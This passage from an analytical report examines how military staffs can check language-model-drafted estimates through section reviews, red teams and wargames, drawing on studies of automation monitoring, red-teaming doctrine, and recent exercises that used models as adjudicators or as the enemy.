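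The two members of a pair together covered 125 decisions, 11% more than one person alone, but they made 169 checks, 50% more than one person. The difference in coverage was not statistically significant, and with so few participants it could be a real gain or chance. If both members had checked at the solo rate and chosen their checks independently, they would have covered about 137 decisions. The automation never failed during the experiment, so these figures measure checking, not errors caught.

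In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring task found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the two members of a team combined did no better than one person. When team members expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and teams then did better than one person. An earlier Berlin experiment by Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), also found that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing among people who shared the task.

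### What carries over to a staff

None of these people were checking an estimate. Most of the participants in the laboratory studies were students with nothing at stake, while an officer who passes a wrong march time may have to answer for it to a brigade commander. Officers can also talk to each other, and the Berlin participants could not. The nurses are a closer match because they were professionals doing their own jobs, but a nurse compares a dose with a written order, and many claims in an estimate can't be compared with any such record. A chief of staff therefore can't use the percentages to predict how many errors a second checker would catch. But the tendency to check less when somebody else is also checking has appeared in several experiments, so it seems safer to assume that officers share it.

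Division avoids most of this problem, because an owner who knows that nobody else will check a claim can't leave it to someone else. But some work is still shared. Two officers are responsible for each spanning claim, and six sections for the word "supportable". An approval chain can have the same effect. The sections may check lightly because the chief of staff will read the whole order, and the chief of staff may read it quickly because the sections have approved it. Rank makes this worse. Koyama and colleagues note that a junior nurse may not correct a senior one, and a captain may likewise hesitate to question a figure that a colonel has already accepted.

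Software can have this effect as well. Pinker's *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* describes later work led by Cymek in which people working alongside a robot paid less attention to detail than people working alone. If a staff runs a draft through an automated checker before the sections see it, some sections will probably read it less closely.

Anyone who checks a machine draft is also primed to agree with it unless the staff takes steps to prevent this. The officer reads "the march takes five hours" before looking for the evidence, much as the second nurse hears the dose before looking at the syringe. An outsider who repeats the check reads the same sentence, and if the owner has already initialed it, the outsider has a further reason to agree.

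Naming one responsible person speeds up review. At Meta, authors often assigned a change to a whole team, and each member could assume a colleague would review it. Rigby and colleagues ran another randomized trial, with 12,500 authors, in which the tool also picked one person at random from the three best-suited reviewers. Changes spent 11.6% less time in review, and reviewers spent about as long on each one as before, so they don't seem to have rushed. The trial did not measure how many faults they caught.

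The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested professional airline pilots in a simulator and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Together with the Berlin results, this suggests that naming a person to check, as the Fort Polk captains recommend for each product class, will work better if that person expects to be told how well they checked. When a claim spans two officers' areas, one of them could be answerable for the whole claim.

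A staff can also duplicate only some of the checks. In the invented example, a second check of all 120 claims takes 720 officer-minutes, but a second check of the 20 most important takes 120. The best claims to check twice are those that would change the commander's choice if they were wrong, and whose errors nobody is likely to notice before the operation starts. The capacity of the only road to the river is one such claim, but a unit designation probably isn't, because the unit will ask if it's wrong.

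## Red teams as independent checkers

A red team uses outsiders to examine what the staff has concluded from the facts in an estimate. They take most of those facts as given, because an outsider who repeated the G-4's fuel calculation, for example, would only duplicate the G-4's work and take longer.

### How a red team takes an estimate apart

The invented draft for the river crossing ended with "The attack is supportable." A red team would first list what must be true for that to hold. The draft puts one enemy battalion on the far bank, and the G-2 can compare that with today's reports. But the plan works only if the battalion is still alone at 0900 tomorrow. No report can confirm this, so it is an assumption, even though the draft's sentence about the battalion reads like a fact. The red team would also list the assumptions that the river won't rise much overnight and that the enemy won't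 shell the only paved road.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Planning Process* (2026) has planners ask whether each assumption is logical and realistic, whether planning can continue without it, and whether it assumes away something the enemy can do. A red team can go further by supposing that each assumption is false and seeing what happens to the conclusion. Suppose a brigade plans to attack across a river. If the river rises a few inches, the attack still goes ahead, but if a second enemy battalion arrives overnight, the brigade may be too weak to force a crossing. The team can then spend its time on enemy reinforcements instead of the river level.

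Next the red team looks for contrary evidence and builds a rival explanation. The Marine Corps manual includes a tool called analysis of competing hypotheses, which compares the same reports with several explanations. If the staff believes the enemy is weak at the crossing site, the red team might propose that the enemy wants the division to cross there, where enemy artillery can hit a crowded bank.

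| Possible report | "The enemy is weak here" | "The enemy wants us to cross here" |
|---|---|---|
| One battalion on the far bank | Fits | Fits |
| Artillery moving within range of the crossing | Hard to explain | Fits |
| The enemy's reserve leaving for another sector | Fits | Hard to explain |

The estimate rests on the sighting of a single battalion, which fits both explanations. Knowing where the enemy's guns and reserve are could show which is right, so the red team asks the G-2 to find them. A language model asked for an estimate often gives only one account of the enemy, and a staff section that checks it claim by claim may never consider another.

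The team can also run a premortem, in which members imagine that the crossing has failed and work backward to the likely causes. Because a premortem starts from the operation instead of the draft, it can find risks the draft doesn't mention. The team then reports its findings to whoever commissioned the review, ideally the commander, and usually shares them with the planners.

### Why it can't replace the sections

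Red teams are poorly placed to catch a wrong number. The Marine Corps manual includes an invented G-4 estimate in which one regiment can store 102,100 units of fuel (presumably gallons) but burns 139,943 a day in the assault, leaving it 37,843 short each day. If a machine draft gave the shortfall as 27,843, a logistics officer could find the error with one subtraction. A red team would probably reason from the wrong figure, because it has no fuel reports of its own. *Don't Box in the Red Team*, in Armed Forces Journal, similarly argues that red teamers are trained to find faulty logic and bias, which doesn't qualify them to act as a shadow staff.

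A red team should notice that the same estimate assumes the logistics units will deliver a day's fuel every day, yet lists convoy security among its shortfalls. Even if the arithmetic is right, the regiment could run out of fuel if the enemy stops a convoy. The estimate does not work out how many missed convoys the attack could survive.

The sections and the red team can work at the same time and then exchange results. A staff that has the capacity for only one should keep the section checks, since a clever argument about the enemy's intentions is of little use if the count of enemy battalions is wrong.

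### What independence means

A red team's independence depends partly on who is in it. Its members shouldn't have written the draft or, if an AI wrote it, the instructions the AI was given. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) recommends forming a team for a particular project and mixing subject experts with good analysts who don't know the subject. It gives six members as the ideal size and four to eight as workable.

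The reporting line affects whether the commander hears what the team finds. FAS's *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* quotes a 2016 note from the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff, which calls for organizational, physical and intellectual separation between red teams and the intelligence staff. Different people should also approve the two groups' products, even when both groups study the same problem. In the Marine Corps, the red team reports to the chief of staff. This keeps the G-2 and G-3 from controlling it, but the chief of staff also runs the planning timetable and so has a reason to dislike findings that would force changes to it. The Marine Corps manual allows separate red team briefings to the commander, which seems safer.

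A red team should also see the source reports, because with only the finished estimate it can test the logic but can't see which reports the model ignored. The briefing agent in the Fort Leavenworth experiment had the same limitation. The team should also use a different method from the staff sections, because if it goes through the draft claim by claim with the same checklist, it mostly repeats their work with less expertise.

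Some advocates of red teaming would give up part of this separation. In *Maximize Your Returns*, an Army War College article, Oren (2026) argues that trained red team members should work as dedicated planners throughout and help generate courses of action. They would then influence the plan early, when changes are easy to make. But an officer who proposed a course of action is no longer an independent judge of it, so someone else would have to check it.

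### Practice in four forces

American doctrine on red teaming varies by service. Oren counts ten mentions of it in the U.S. Army's planning manual, FM 5-0, which has more than 400 pages. The manual places qualified people mainly in higher headquarters, includes them in the wargame and has them help the planning team with operational design, the broad framing of the problem. Oren counts 61 mentions in the Marine Corps manual, which suggests tools for each planning step and requires school-trained members. These counts are a crude measure because they show what doctrine writers cared about, not whether anyone fills the posts.

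The British moved away from formal red teams in 2021. The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook promotes a "red team mindset", in which planners check their own work with quick techniques, because separate teams take time to set up and need scarce staff. It still describes external teams as very effective where a headquarters has the time and people for them. At the top of the ministry, an office of net assessment and challenge gives the defence secretary independent advice, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023).

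A war college paper in The Forge (2023) criticizes the 2019 edition of Australia's joint planning manual for having no red team concept. Red teaming techniques were available in the country, in *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming*, which Kardos and Dexter wrote for the Australian defence department's science organization. The war college paper suggests that planners without a red team pause between steps and review their work against red team guidance. Like the British mindset, this takes few resources and is available to any staff, but it leaves planners questioning their own assumptions.

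### How many drafts red teams could review

The U.S. Army founded a red team school, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, at Fort Leavenworth in 2004, after its planning failures in Iraq. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, writes that within a decade many of the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, had adopted similar methods. She served on the red team at one of them, Central Command, in 2012–13. Many of the commands have since dropped their standing red teams and kept only the cells that imitate the enemy.

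Coffee or Die Magazine reported that the army planned to move the school's $2.5 million budget to other priorities. Oren dates the cut to October 2021, but the article he cites appeared a year earlier, when the closure was still only planned. Gerber also dates the closure to 2021 and says the army named no successor.

In September 2024, a query of the Army's personnel structure found 235 positions coded for red team members across the active Army, National Guard and Army Reserve. The figure doesn't show how many of those positions have a trained person in them, and some trained officers hold other jobs.

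Even if trained people filled all 235 of the army's red-team posts, they couldn't review everything that machines can draft. A hypothetical division with four brigades of four battalions each would have 21 headquarters, including its own. A team of six in each would require 126 people, so 235 people would cover fewer than two such divisions, and the army has more than fifteen.

Pooling the posts might not provide enough reviewers for even one division. They would make 39 teams of six. If a review takes three hours and each team can do three a day, the teams could review 117 estimates a day. If every headquarters in the invented division had a model draft one estimate a day for each warfighting function, the division would produce 126 a day. It might produce fewer, since battalions don't usually write six full estimates, or more, since a staff may update its estimates more than once a day.

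Red teams therefore have to be selective. A division's team could examine only the three or four assumptions on which the commander's choice depends, whichever section they come from. For brigades and battalions, Oren proposes reopening a school and adding the red team qualification to existing posts in every main staff section. Gerber would give all new planners some training, perhaps only two hours, and keep permanent teams for commands that continuously plan complex, high-stakes operations. Both proposals would spread the skill widely at low cost, but officers who red-team as a side duty will often review plans that they or their closest colleagues wrote.

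### Whether assigned dissent improves decisions

A red team disagrees because it is assigned to, as was the devil's advocate, the Catholic Church official who argued against candidates for sainthood. Experiments suggest that assigned dissent helps, but less than real disagreement.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared three ways for groups to solve a business strategy problem in the laboratory. Some groups sought consensus, some had part of the group criticize the other part's recommendation, and some had one part build a counterplan from opposing assumptions. Both kinds of structured conflict produced better recommendations than consensus. Building a counterplan was best for identifying good assumptions, which favors developing a rival explanation over only criticizing the draft. But the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the result.

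Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared real and assigned disagreement. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all members had privately chosen the same option beforehand, while in others one member preferred a different option. Half the groups also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already favor, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did.

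Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a person who sincerely held a minority view with people playing devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted the rest of the group to produce more and better ideas than a devil's advocate did, even one known to believe the assigned position.

None of these groups were military staffs checking estimates, and an officer may take criticism from a trained red team more seriously than a student takes it from a classmate playing a role. Still, the results suggest including someone on the red team who already doubts the plan, if the staff has such a person. They also suggest giving the team time to form its own view of the enemy, so that its members believe what they argue. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a token devil's advocate can do harm by making the staff more confident in a plan that nobody has really tested.

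A red team's objections can also be right and still not change the plans. In 2013, according to Gerber, Central Command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. Her red team challenged both assumptions. The Afghan government fell in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. Planners acknowledged the alternatives at the time, but nobody had ordered plans for them and no rule required the planners to show the alternatives to decision-makers. Gerber supports red teaming and chose these two cases herself, and she doesn't say how often her team's warnings proved wrong.

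Gerber's remedy comes from the American intelligence agencies, which since 2015 have had to state their main assumptions, present credible alternatives and record why they set the alternatives aside. A commander could require the same of planners who reject a red team finding. For a brigade order, this could be one sentence per finding, and the record would later show whether the planners or the red team had judged better.

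### The cost in time

Planners object that red teams slow them down and turn colleagues into opponents. Gerber replies that it is better to check during planning than to discover in battle that a partner's forces can't fight or that the supplies won't arrive. She says the purpose is to test the plan's logic, not to second-guess the commander.

Her reply is persuasive for a campaign plan that a command will revise for years, but weaker for a division that has eight hours to write an order, because time spent finding a flaw leaves less time to fix it. Oren concedes that red teaming can lengthen planning, and the UK Ministry of Defence expects the more formal techniques to take several hours.

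A three-hour review by six people takes 18 officer-hours, about a quarter of the labor that machine drafting saved in the Fort Leavenworth experiment. But if the rest of the staff waited for the review, it would use up all three hours of elapsed time that drafting saved. A staff can avoid most of the delay by starting the red team during mission analysis and running its review at the same time as the section checks. It can also set a deadline after which only a finding that would change the commander's choice can delay the order.

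### A language model as the red team

A language model could do some of this work in headquarters that have no red team. It can write forty objections in a minute or two, draw on subjects that nobody in a battalion has studied, and repeat the process whenever the draft changes. It also has no career reason to avoid contradicting a colonel.

Researchers have begun to test the idea in ordinary group decisions. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes instructions for a model that acts as devil's advocate while a group chooses among job applicants. The model identifies the group's current favorite, picks a rival and argues for that person in no more than 75 words, without inventing facts. A staff could adapt this by having the model name the most important assumption and argue for a specific alternative, which would be more useful than a general list of risks.

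*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports interviews with people who had made group decisions with a model playing this role. One junior participant felt less alone in holding a different opinion, an effect that could help a captain who doubts a plan the colonel favors. But participants described the effect on the decisions as subtle, and one thought that if the outcome would be the same, it would be better to save the energy and decide without AI. Interviews can't show whether the decisions improved. According to *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), most earlier studies of language models in decision-making used simple or generic tasks.

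There is less military evidence. Oren cites a trial in which the U.S. Marine Corps Forces Reserve used ChatGPT as the red team in a wargame. Major Stephen Houghton, who reported on the trial in 2023, found the output impressive at first but saw no coherent strategy behind it. Oren takes this as a reason to keep humans in the role. The trial is weak support for that conclusion, because models have improved greatly since 2023 and directing an enemy force is a different task from finding weak assumptions in an estimate.

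None of these studies measured whether a model can identify the assumption that would make a plan fail. A model can easily produce many objections, but officers have to spend time answering them. Answering forty objections at ten minutes each takes almost seven officer-hours, and the important one may be far down the list. A model told to object will also find fault with a sound plan, so the commander learns nothing from the mere fact that it objects. If it shares the drafting model's blind spots, it may miss the objection that matters.

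For now, it seems safer to use a model to suggest questions, as the executive officer did at Fort Polk, and have a person decide which ones the staff must answer. A school could test whether a model can do more by planting weak assumptions in a set of estimates and giving them to officers, to a model, and to officers working with a model. The test would also need to include some sound estimates and count the assumptions found, the false alarms, and the hours spent.

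## Wargaming as a test of the estimates

A staff holds a wargame to improve the plan, but the players must use the figures in the estimates, so the game also tests those figures.

### How a turn works

The sections gather around a map to wargame one course of action, and an officer from the G-2 plays the enemy commander. Each turn covers one event, task or period of time. The G-3 describes what the friendly force does (the action), the enemy player responds (the reaction), and the G-3 answers that response (the counteraction). Marine Corps University's *5-32 WG Process* explains that the friendly side moves twice because the wargame is meant to test and refine the friendly plan rather than the enemy's.

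At each friendly move, every section states what its function can support. A recorder enters the results in a synchronization matrix and logs any shortfall. Afterwards, the sections correct their estimates. The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* lists this task among the wargame's activities.

Suppose the draft for the river crossing continues: "The leading tanks leave the far bank at noon and reach the ridge at 1500, an hour before the enemy reserve. Fuel is sufficient for the advance." The ridge is 60 km from the river. The G-3 checks the first sentence and finds 20 km an hour reasonable. The G-4 checks the second and finds it true, because fuel trucks will refill the tanks on the far bank. Both claims pass. In the first turn, the brigade crosses the river without trouble. The second turn goes like this:

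| Move | What the players state | What the recorder writes |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly action | G-3: the tanks leave at noon | At the ridge by 1500 |
| Enemy reaction | G-2, as the enemy: my reserve heads for the ridge | Enemy at the ridge by 1600 |
| Friendly counteraction | G-3: the tanks keep going to get there first. G-4: they have fuel for 50 km, and refueling takes two hours | Shortfall: tanks arrive at 1700, an hour after the enemy |

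The march time assumed no halt, but the fuel figure assumed a two-hour halt. Together they made a spanning claim, one that depends on facts held by more than one section, but nobody had marked it as one because the draft never mentions a halt. The conflict became clear when the G-3 and the G-4 had to support the same move. The staff can now send the fuel trucks across earlier, refuel one company first, or use artillery to slow the enemy reserve.

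The recorder needs a timetable detailed enough to show this. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, recommends that a division plan each phase day by day and then wargame the next fight in two-hour blocks, using updated running estimates. A day-by-day matrix would show the tanks and the enemy reserve at the ridge on the same day, and the recorder would miss the problem.

Playing a later event can also expose something the staff should have done earlier. Bies (2024), in *Defining Conditions for Success*, gives an example from the army's National Training Center in California. While wargaming the breach of an obstacle, a staff sees that the crew of the breaching vehicle cannot test its mine-clearing charge once the attack has begun, so it makes the test a condition for starting. Bies also describes asking a battalion battle captain and a mortar platoon leader to write down what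 "in position, ready to fire" meant. Their answers differed, and neither mentioned ammunition. Players can also disagree about what "supportable" means without noticing until they have to act on it.

A wargame with eight officers playing for three hours takes 24 officer-hours. The plan needs a wargame anyway, so checking the estimates takes no extra officer time if the staff was already going to hold one. However, Harrell writes that in most warfighter exercises, divisions do no course of action analysis and a conceptual plan goes straight to publication, so those divisions would have to find the 24 officer-hours.

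### What the game misses

A wargame tests whether the estimates are consistent with one another, not whether they are true. Suppose two enemy battalions hold the far bank of a river, but the figure is one in both the AI draft and the G-2's estimate. The enemy player defends with one battalion, and the recorder notes that the crossing succeeded. Because every player accepted the figure, nothing in the game could contradict it, and the staff may trust it more afterwards.

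A clash between two claims also does not show which of them is wrong. In the example, the G-4's consumption rate might be out of date and the tanks might have enough fuel for the whole 60 km, so somebody still has to check the fuel reports.

The game also tests only the turns the staff plays. If the staff had stopped after the crossing, it would have missed the fuel problem. If the enemy has three plausible reactions in each turn, there are three lines of play after one turn, nine after two and 27 after three. A staff that plays two turns along one line has seen one of the nine.

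Time pressure makes this worse. Bies writes that units short of time typically cut back or skip wargaming, and Guyer, Rovzar and Sprang (2021), in *Wargaming*, also blame lack of time for poor wargames. Bies suggests playing only a few critical events, which in an attack might be crossing the start line, breaching an obstacle, isolating the objective and fighting on it. This is sensible, but it would leave out refueling on a riverbank, which happens between critical events. A staff that jumps from the crossing to the fight on the ridge could place the tanks there at 1500 without checking how they got there.

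### Playing more turns with a model

A language model can make the turns faster. In November 2025, two groups of 16 students at the Command and General Staff College wargamed a joint campaign in the Indo-Pacific with an agent on Vantage, the platform used in the mission analysis experiment. The sections entered their tasks and locations in a synchronization matrix, and the agent returned 800 to 1,200 words on what happened, including losses, new positions and fuel stocks. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by the instructors Williams and Joyce and four student officers, describes the exercise.

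The groups completed nine turns and one limited branch in under three hours, while teams working by hand managed one or two turns. It is unclear from the article whether each group played nine turns or the two played nine between them. Even if the total was nine, the groups averaged four and a half turns each, more than twice as many as the best manual team. In turn 6, which the manual teams never reached, the agent identified a fuel shortfall at a staging base that the sustainment planners hadn't noticed.

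Williams and colleagues also argue that the nine turns were equivalent to 900 played by hand, because the agent ran hundreds of probabilistic iterations in each. Repeated runs can show how much luck might change a result. But if the missile accuracy table is wrong, every run repeats the error.

The officers corrected the agent repeatedly in huddles of 60 to 90 seconds. They raised the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated missile salvos, made its loss estimates less optimistic, and restated the context when the conversation grew too long for the model to hold. Reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes at a normal speed, so the huddles were too short to read the output, let alone check it. The officers may have read it during the rest of the turn, which lasted 15 to 25 minutes. Williams and colleagues report that the groups using AI found 40% more risks and branches than the others,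 but they don't explain how they counted or say how many of the risks were real.

Some of the agent's errors would have hidden weaknesses in a calculation rather than in a story about the enemy, and other evidence suggests this is common. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report on Army War College experiments with theater army staff officers in U.S. Army Northern Command. They found that language models lacked reliable computation, real geospatial reasoning, and dependable memory beyond the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The fuel problem at the ridge needs all three, because it involves a sum, a distance, and a record in turn 2 of what the tanks burned in turn 1.

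Wilcox and Metcalf give no error rates, and models have improved since those experiments, especially at mathematics. A staff can also work around the weaknesses, as the organizers of the November exercise did by giving the agent probability tables, laying a labeled grid over the map, and having officers remind it of the context. A more thorough approach is to move the calculations out of the language model. In *IFPV* (2026), a language model generates the plans, while a separate simulation handles movement, weapon ranges, hits and damage, and plays counteractions against the plans.

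### Who judges the result

When a model judges what happens when the two sides meet in a wargame, its judgment can depend on how the staff describes the plan. Weist and Kepley, who ran the mission analysis experiment, tested this with another student, Braxton Musgrove, and published the results in *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, February 2026). Human planners supplied the friendly actions, and an agent comparable to GPT-4.1 played the enemy's reactions and judged the outcomes.

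For the first course of action, the students gave the agent every friendly action, sorted by warfighting function. The results consistently favored the friendly side, and the staff often had to intervene. For the second course of action, they ran two agents in parallel. One received the same detailed format, and the other received only the main effort and key tasks. The staff found the results far more realistic from the agent that received less detail.

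Weist and his students think that too much detail constrained the model's reasoning. Another possibility is that a long list of friendly actions, with no comparable list for the enemy, makes the friendly side look stronger. The comparison covered only one course of action, and the staff itself judged what was realistic. But the finding matters for machine-written plans, which are usually long and detailed. If the staff pastes the whole plan into the adjudicating agent, the staff recreates the prompt that favored friendly forces.

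In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies tried to fix more than five enemy companies in place. The agent left the battalion at 75% of its combat power and cut the enemy to 40%. The staff thought this was too optimistic. When they asked why, the agent pointed to the aircraft and artillery supporting the attack, which it had treated as fully available. The planners had been assuming, without noticing, that this support would have little effect. They reran the turn with different levels of support:

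| Close air support | Artillery | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

Weist and his students take this as proof that the model's original logic was sound. It shows that the model's answers move in a sensible direction when the inputs change, but not that a real battalion would keep 75% of its strength. More usefully, the staff found a hidden assumption that the aircraft would be available. The staff would need to check that with the officers who control the aircraft, because reruns can't settle it.

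Players may defend the machine even when a game exposes a flaw in its plan. Wilcox and Metcalf describe a game at the Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked valid but didn't account for limits on resources. The players realized this thirty minutes into the game, but one of them still objected, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost because they were slow to change the plan. This single anecdote suggests that players can find an error within half an hour but may then need more time to act on it.

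### A model as the enemy

The fullest recent test of a model as the opponent comes from George Mason University's National Security Institute. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which fifteen defense attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0 as Russia. The crisis began with a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. In each turn, the model produced one national decision based on Russian priorities, the interests of Russian institutions and the risk of escalation.

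The model gave the attachés real trouble. When Norway tried to board the platform, it blocked the approach with armed coast guard ships, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude, staged media footage and began deniable underwater operations. The players disagreed over whether to keep pushing. The attachés and the experts found much of this recognizably Russian.

But the reviewers, who included four outside experts on Russia, also found the model too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or a disproportionate move, and it escalated in measured steps. Its operations also ran without the bottlenecks, corruption and bad reporting that hamper real Russian ones. Wolfe attributes some of this to the prompt, which penalized escalation and contained no profile of Vladimir Putin's behavior. A better prompt might therefore produce a less orderly Russia. There was no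 comparison game with a human playing Russia, so the results can't show how much better a person would have done.

The model also made factual errors. It justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" with a 1974 maritime convention that provides for no such zones, and it offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland. Both errors got past a gamemaster who was looking only for obvious mistakes. The Latvian attaché caught the first error during play.

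An older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), did compare models with people. In it, 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, played a two-move crisis between the United States and China, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated teams playing the same game. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight. The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the instructions required discussion, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Both models are long out of date, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest. Wolfe's game used a later model and a different method, but its reviewers also found that it lacked the volatility that people bring.

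### One model on both sides

None of the exercises above tested a model that drafts the friendly plan and then plays the enemy against it. Officers made the plans at Leavenworth, and the attachés played NATO in the Arctic game. The evidence is therefore indirect, but it suggests which surprises would disappear if one model did both.

If the same model drafts the friendly plan and plays the enemy, the wargame would first lose the surprises that arise when the two sides read the situation differently. For example, the model might misread a terrain report, treat a shallow ford downstream as impassable, and leave it unguarded in the friendly plan. When it plays the enemy from the same report, it probably won't attack across the ford either. The plan then survives because both sides made the same mistake. Using two separate conversations would keep the enemy from seeing the friendly plan, but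 the model could still misread the report the same way in both.

A model may also leave out moves that it rates as unreasonable. If its plan assumes that the enemy will avoid heavy losses, it may play the enemy that way, whereas a real commander might accept those losses to destroy the only bridge. The Arctic game supports this concern, although its prompt encouraged caution.

Subjects missing from the documents are harder still to catch. In another Army War College exercise in July 2025, students wrote policy responses to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the scenario nor their papers mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan didn't raise it, but the facilitator noticed the omission. The exercise shows that a model and its users can miss the same subject while an outsider notices it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can't reason beyond known patterns, which is a lot to infer from one exercise,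 especially since the students missed Taiwan too.

A model that plays the enemy without friction can also make it too strong. The model may move the enemy's reserve to the ridge on time in every game, when the real reserve would be late because its trucks had broken down. The staff might then hold troops back against an attack that the enemy couldn't carry out.

A wargame with one model playing both sides would still expose many errors. The conflict between fuel and march time doesn't depend on a clever enemy, and a model with reliable tables might find it sooner than tired officers would. A staff with no time for a full wargame could reasonably use one model for this kind of check, but it shouldn't count a win in that game as evidence that the plan can survive a real opponent. Weist and his students recommend AI as an opponent because it lacks friendly bias, yet their own detailed prompts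 repeatedly produced results that favored the friendly side.

### Putting a person back in the enemy's chair

A human intelligence officer brings knowledge that didn't come from the draft. An archived army staff guide, *G2*, tells the officer to try to win the game for the enemy, so that the staff has to prepare a response to each enemy course of action. That gives the officer a reason to look for the ford.

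Sullivan (2024), who had led the enemy side in nine American wargames over five years, shows what this can add in *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*. In the invented campaign that opens the article, the enemy finds the one capability on which the rest of the landing depends. It concentrates its missiles on the amphibious ships, because only they can land troops on a beach. The army's transports survive but now need a working port. Sullivan also notes that people who repeatedly play the enemy learn the friendly side's habits, an advantage that a staff officer in the role for one afternoon won't have.

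His games were much larger than a division's wargame, and he had teams of intelligence experts behind him. A division might have one captain, who may know little about the enemy or hesitate to embarrass the G-3. If the captain takes the enemy's strength and intentions from the machine's draft, the staff still gets the model's view of the enemy, despite having a human player. The captain should therefore decide the enemy's aim and first moves from the source reports before reading the draft. Since the G-2 normally supplies the enemy player, this adds little work beyond the preparation. The model can still keep the matrix, track fuel and calculate losses.

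The staff also has to accept results it doesn't like. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American wargame meant to validate a new way of fighting, retired Marine Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper led the enemy side and exposed flaws in the concept. The command reset the game and heavily constrained him, and the public controversy that followed made the game a lasting example of how not to run one. If a model played the enemy, a staff could change the prompt to get a result it preferred, and no human opponent would be there to object as Van Riper did.

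## Why separate checks fail together when sections share a model

Section checks, red teams and wargames each miss some errors. A staff uses all three so that one will catch what another misses, which works only if they tend to miss different errors. Two backup generators in the same basement can each pass every test and still stop in the same flood. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same thing. If every section of a headquarters uses the same language model, an error in that model could get past every section's checks.

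### Which models staffs use in late 2026

American officers can choose between several models for unclassified work. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a web portal for its military and civilian workforce, in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* tells readers they can now get "a first, second and third opinion". Many people could do so. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives the Pentagon's own figure for September.

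The three models are cleared for sensitive unclassified data, but staffs usually write plans for real operations on classified networks. A common tool there is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining intelligence and other military data. Denzel's planners used Anthropic's Claude there. The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic over limits on military use and ordered its removal. In early October, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

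Accounts of the replacement differ. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced Anthropic in Maven. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a television interview in which Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models, which an organization can run on its own computers. He also said that users who build AI applications pick the model. Sankar has a product to sell, and that claim covers only the people who build applications. An officer who opens a finished application may not know which model it uses.

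Ask Sage, the service that offered Denzel's planners several companies' models, is changing its name. Its owner, BigBear.ai, has rebuilt the platform and still offers many models on networks up to the secret level, according to ExecutiveBiz's *BigBear.ai Expands DOW GenAI Platform, Sunsets Ask Sage*. For headquarters with no outside connection, the company also sells a device that runs only the models stored on it. A field headquarters that loses its link could therefore go from many models to one or two, probably when it is busiest. All four agents in the Fort Leavenworth experiment, which ran on Army Vantage, used the same kind of model.

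Most staffs can probably get access to more than one model, but their sections may still use the same one. Tools spread from unit to unit. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon task force that builds AI tools alongside units such as the 101st Airborne Division, relies on trained "champions" to carry them to others, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. This shares good work efficiently, but a section that borrows another's tool also borrows its instructions and, usually, its model. The brigade at Fort Polk gave each staff section its own bot, but six bots can run on one model. None of these accounts lists which model each section of a headquarters uses.

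Changing models later can also be hard. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the slow removal of Claude shows that these systems "are not just plug and play". A chief of staff who discovers that all six sections use the same model may not be able to switch three of them to another by the next day.

NATO acquired Maven in March 2025, according to Il Foglio. An allied staff reviewing an American estimate could therefore be using the same software, though not necessarily the same model or data.

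### How a shared model connects the checks

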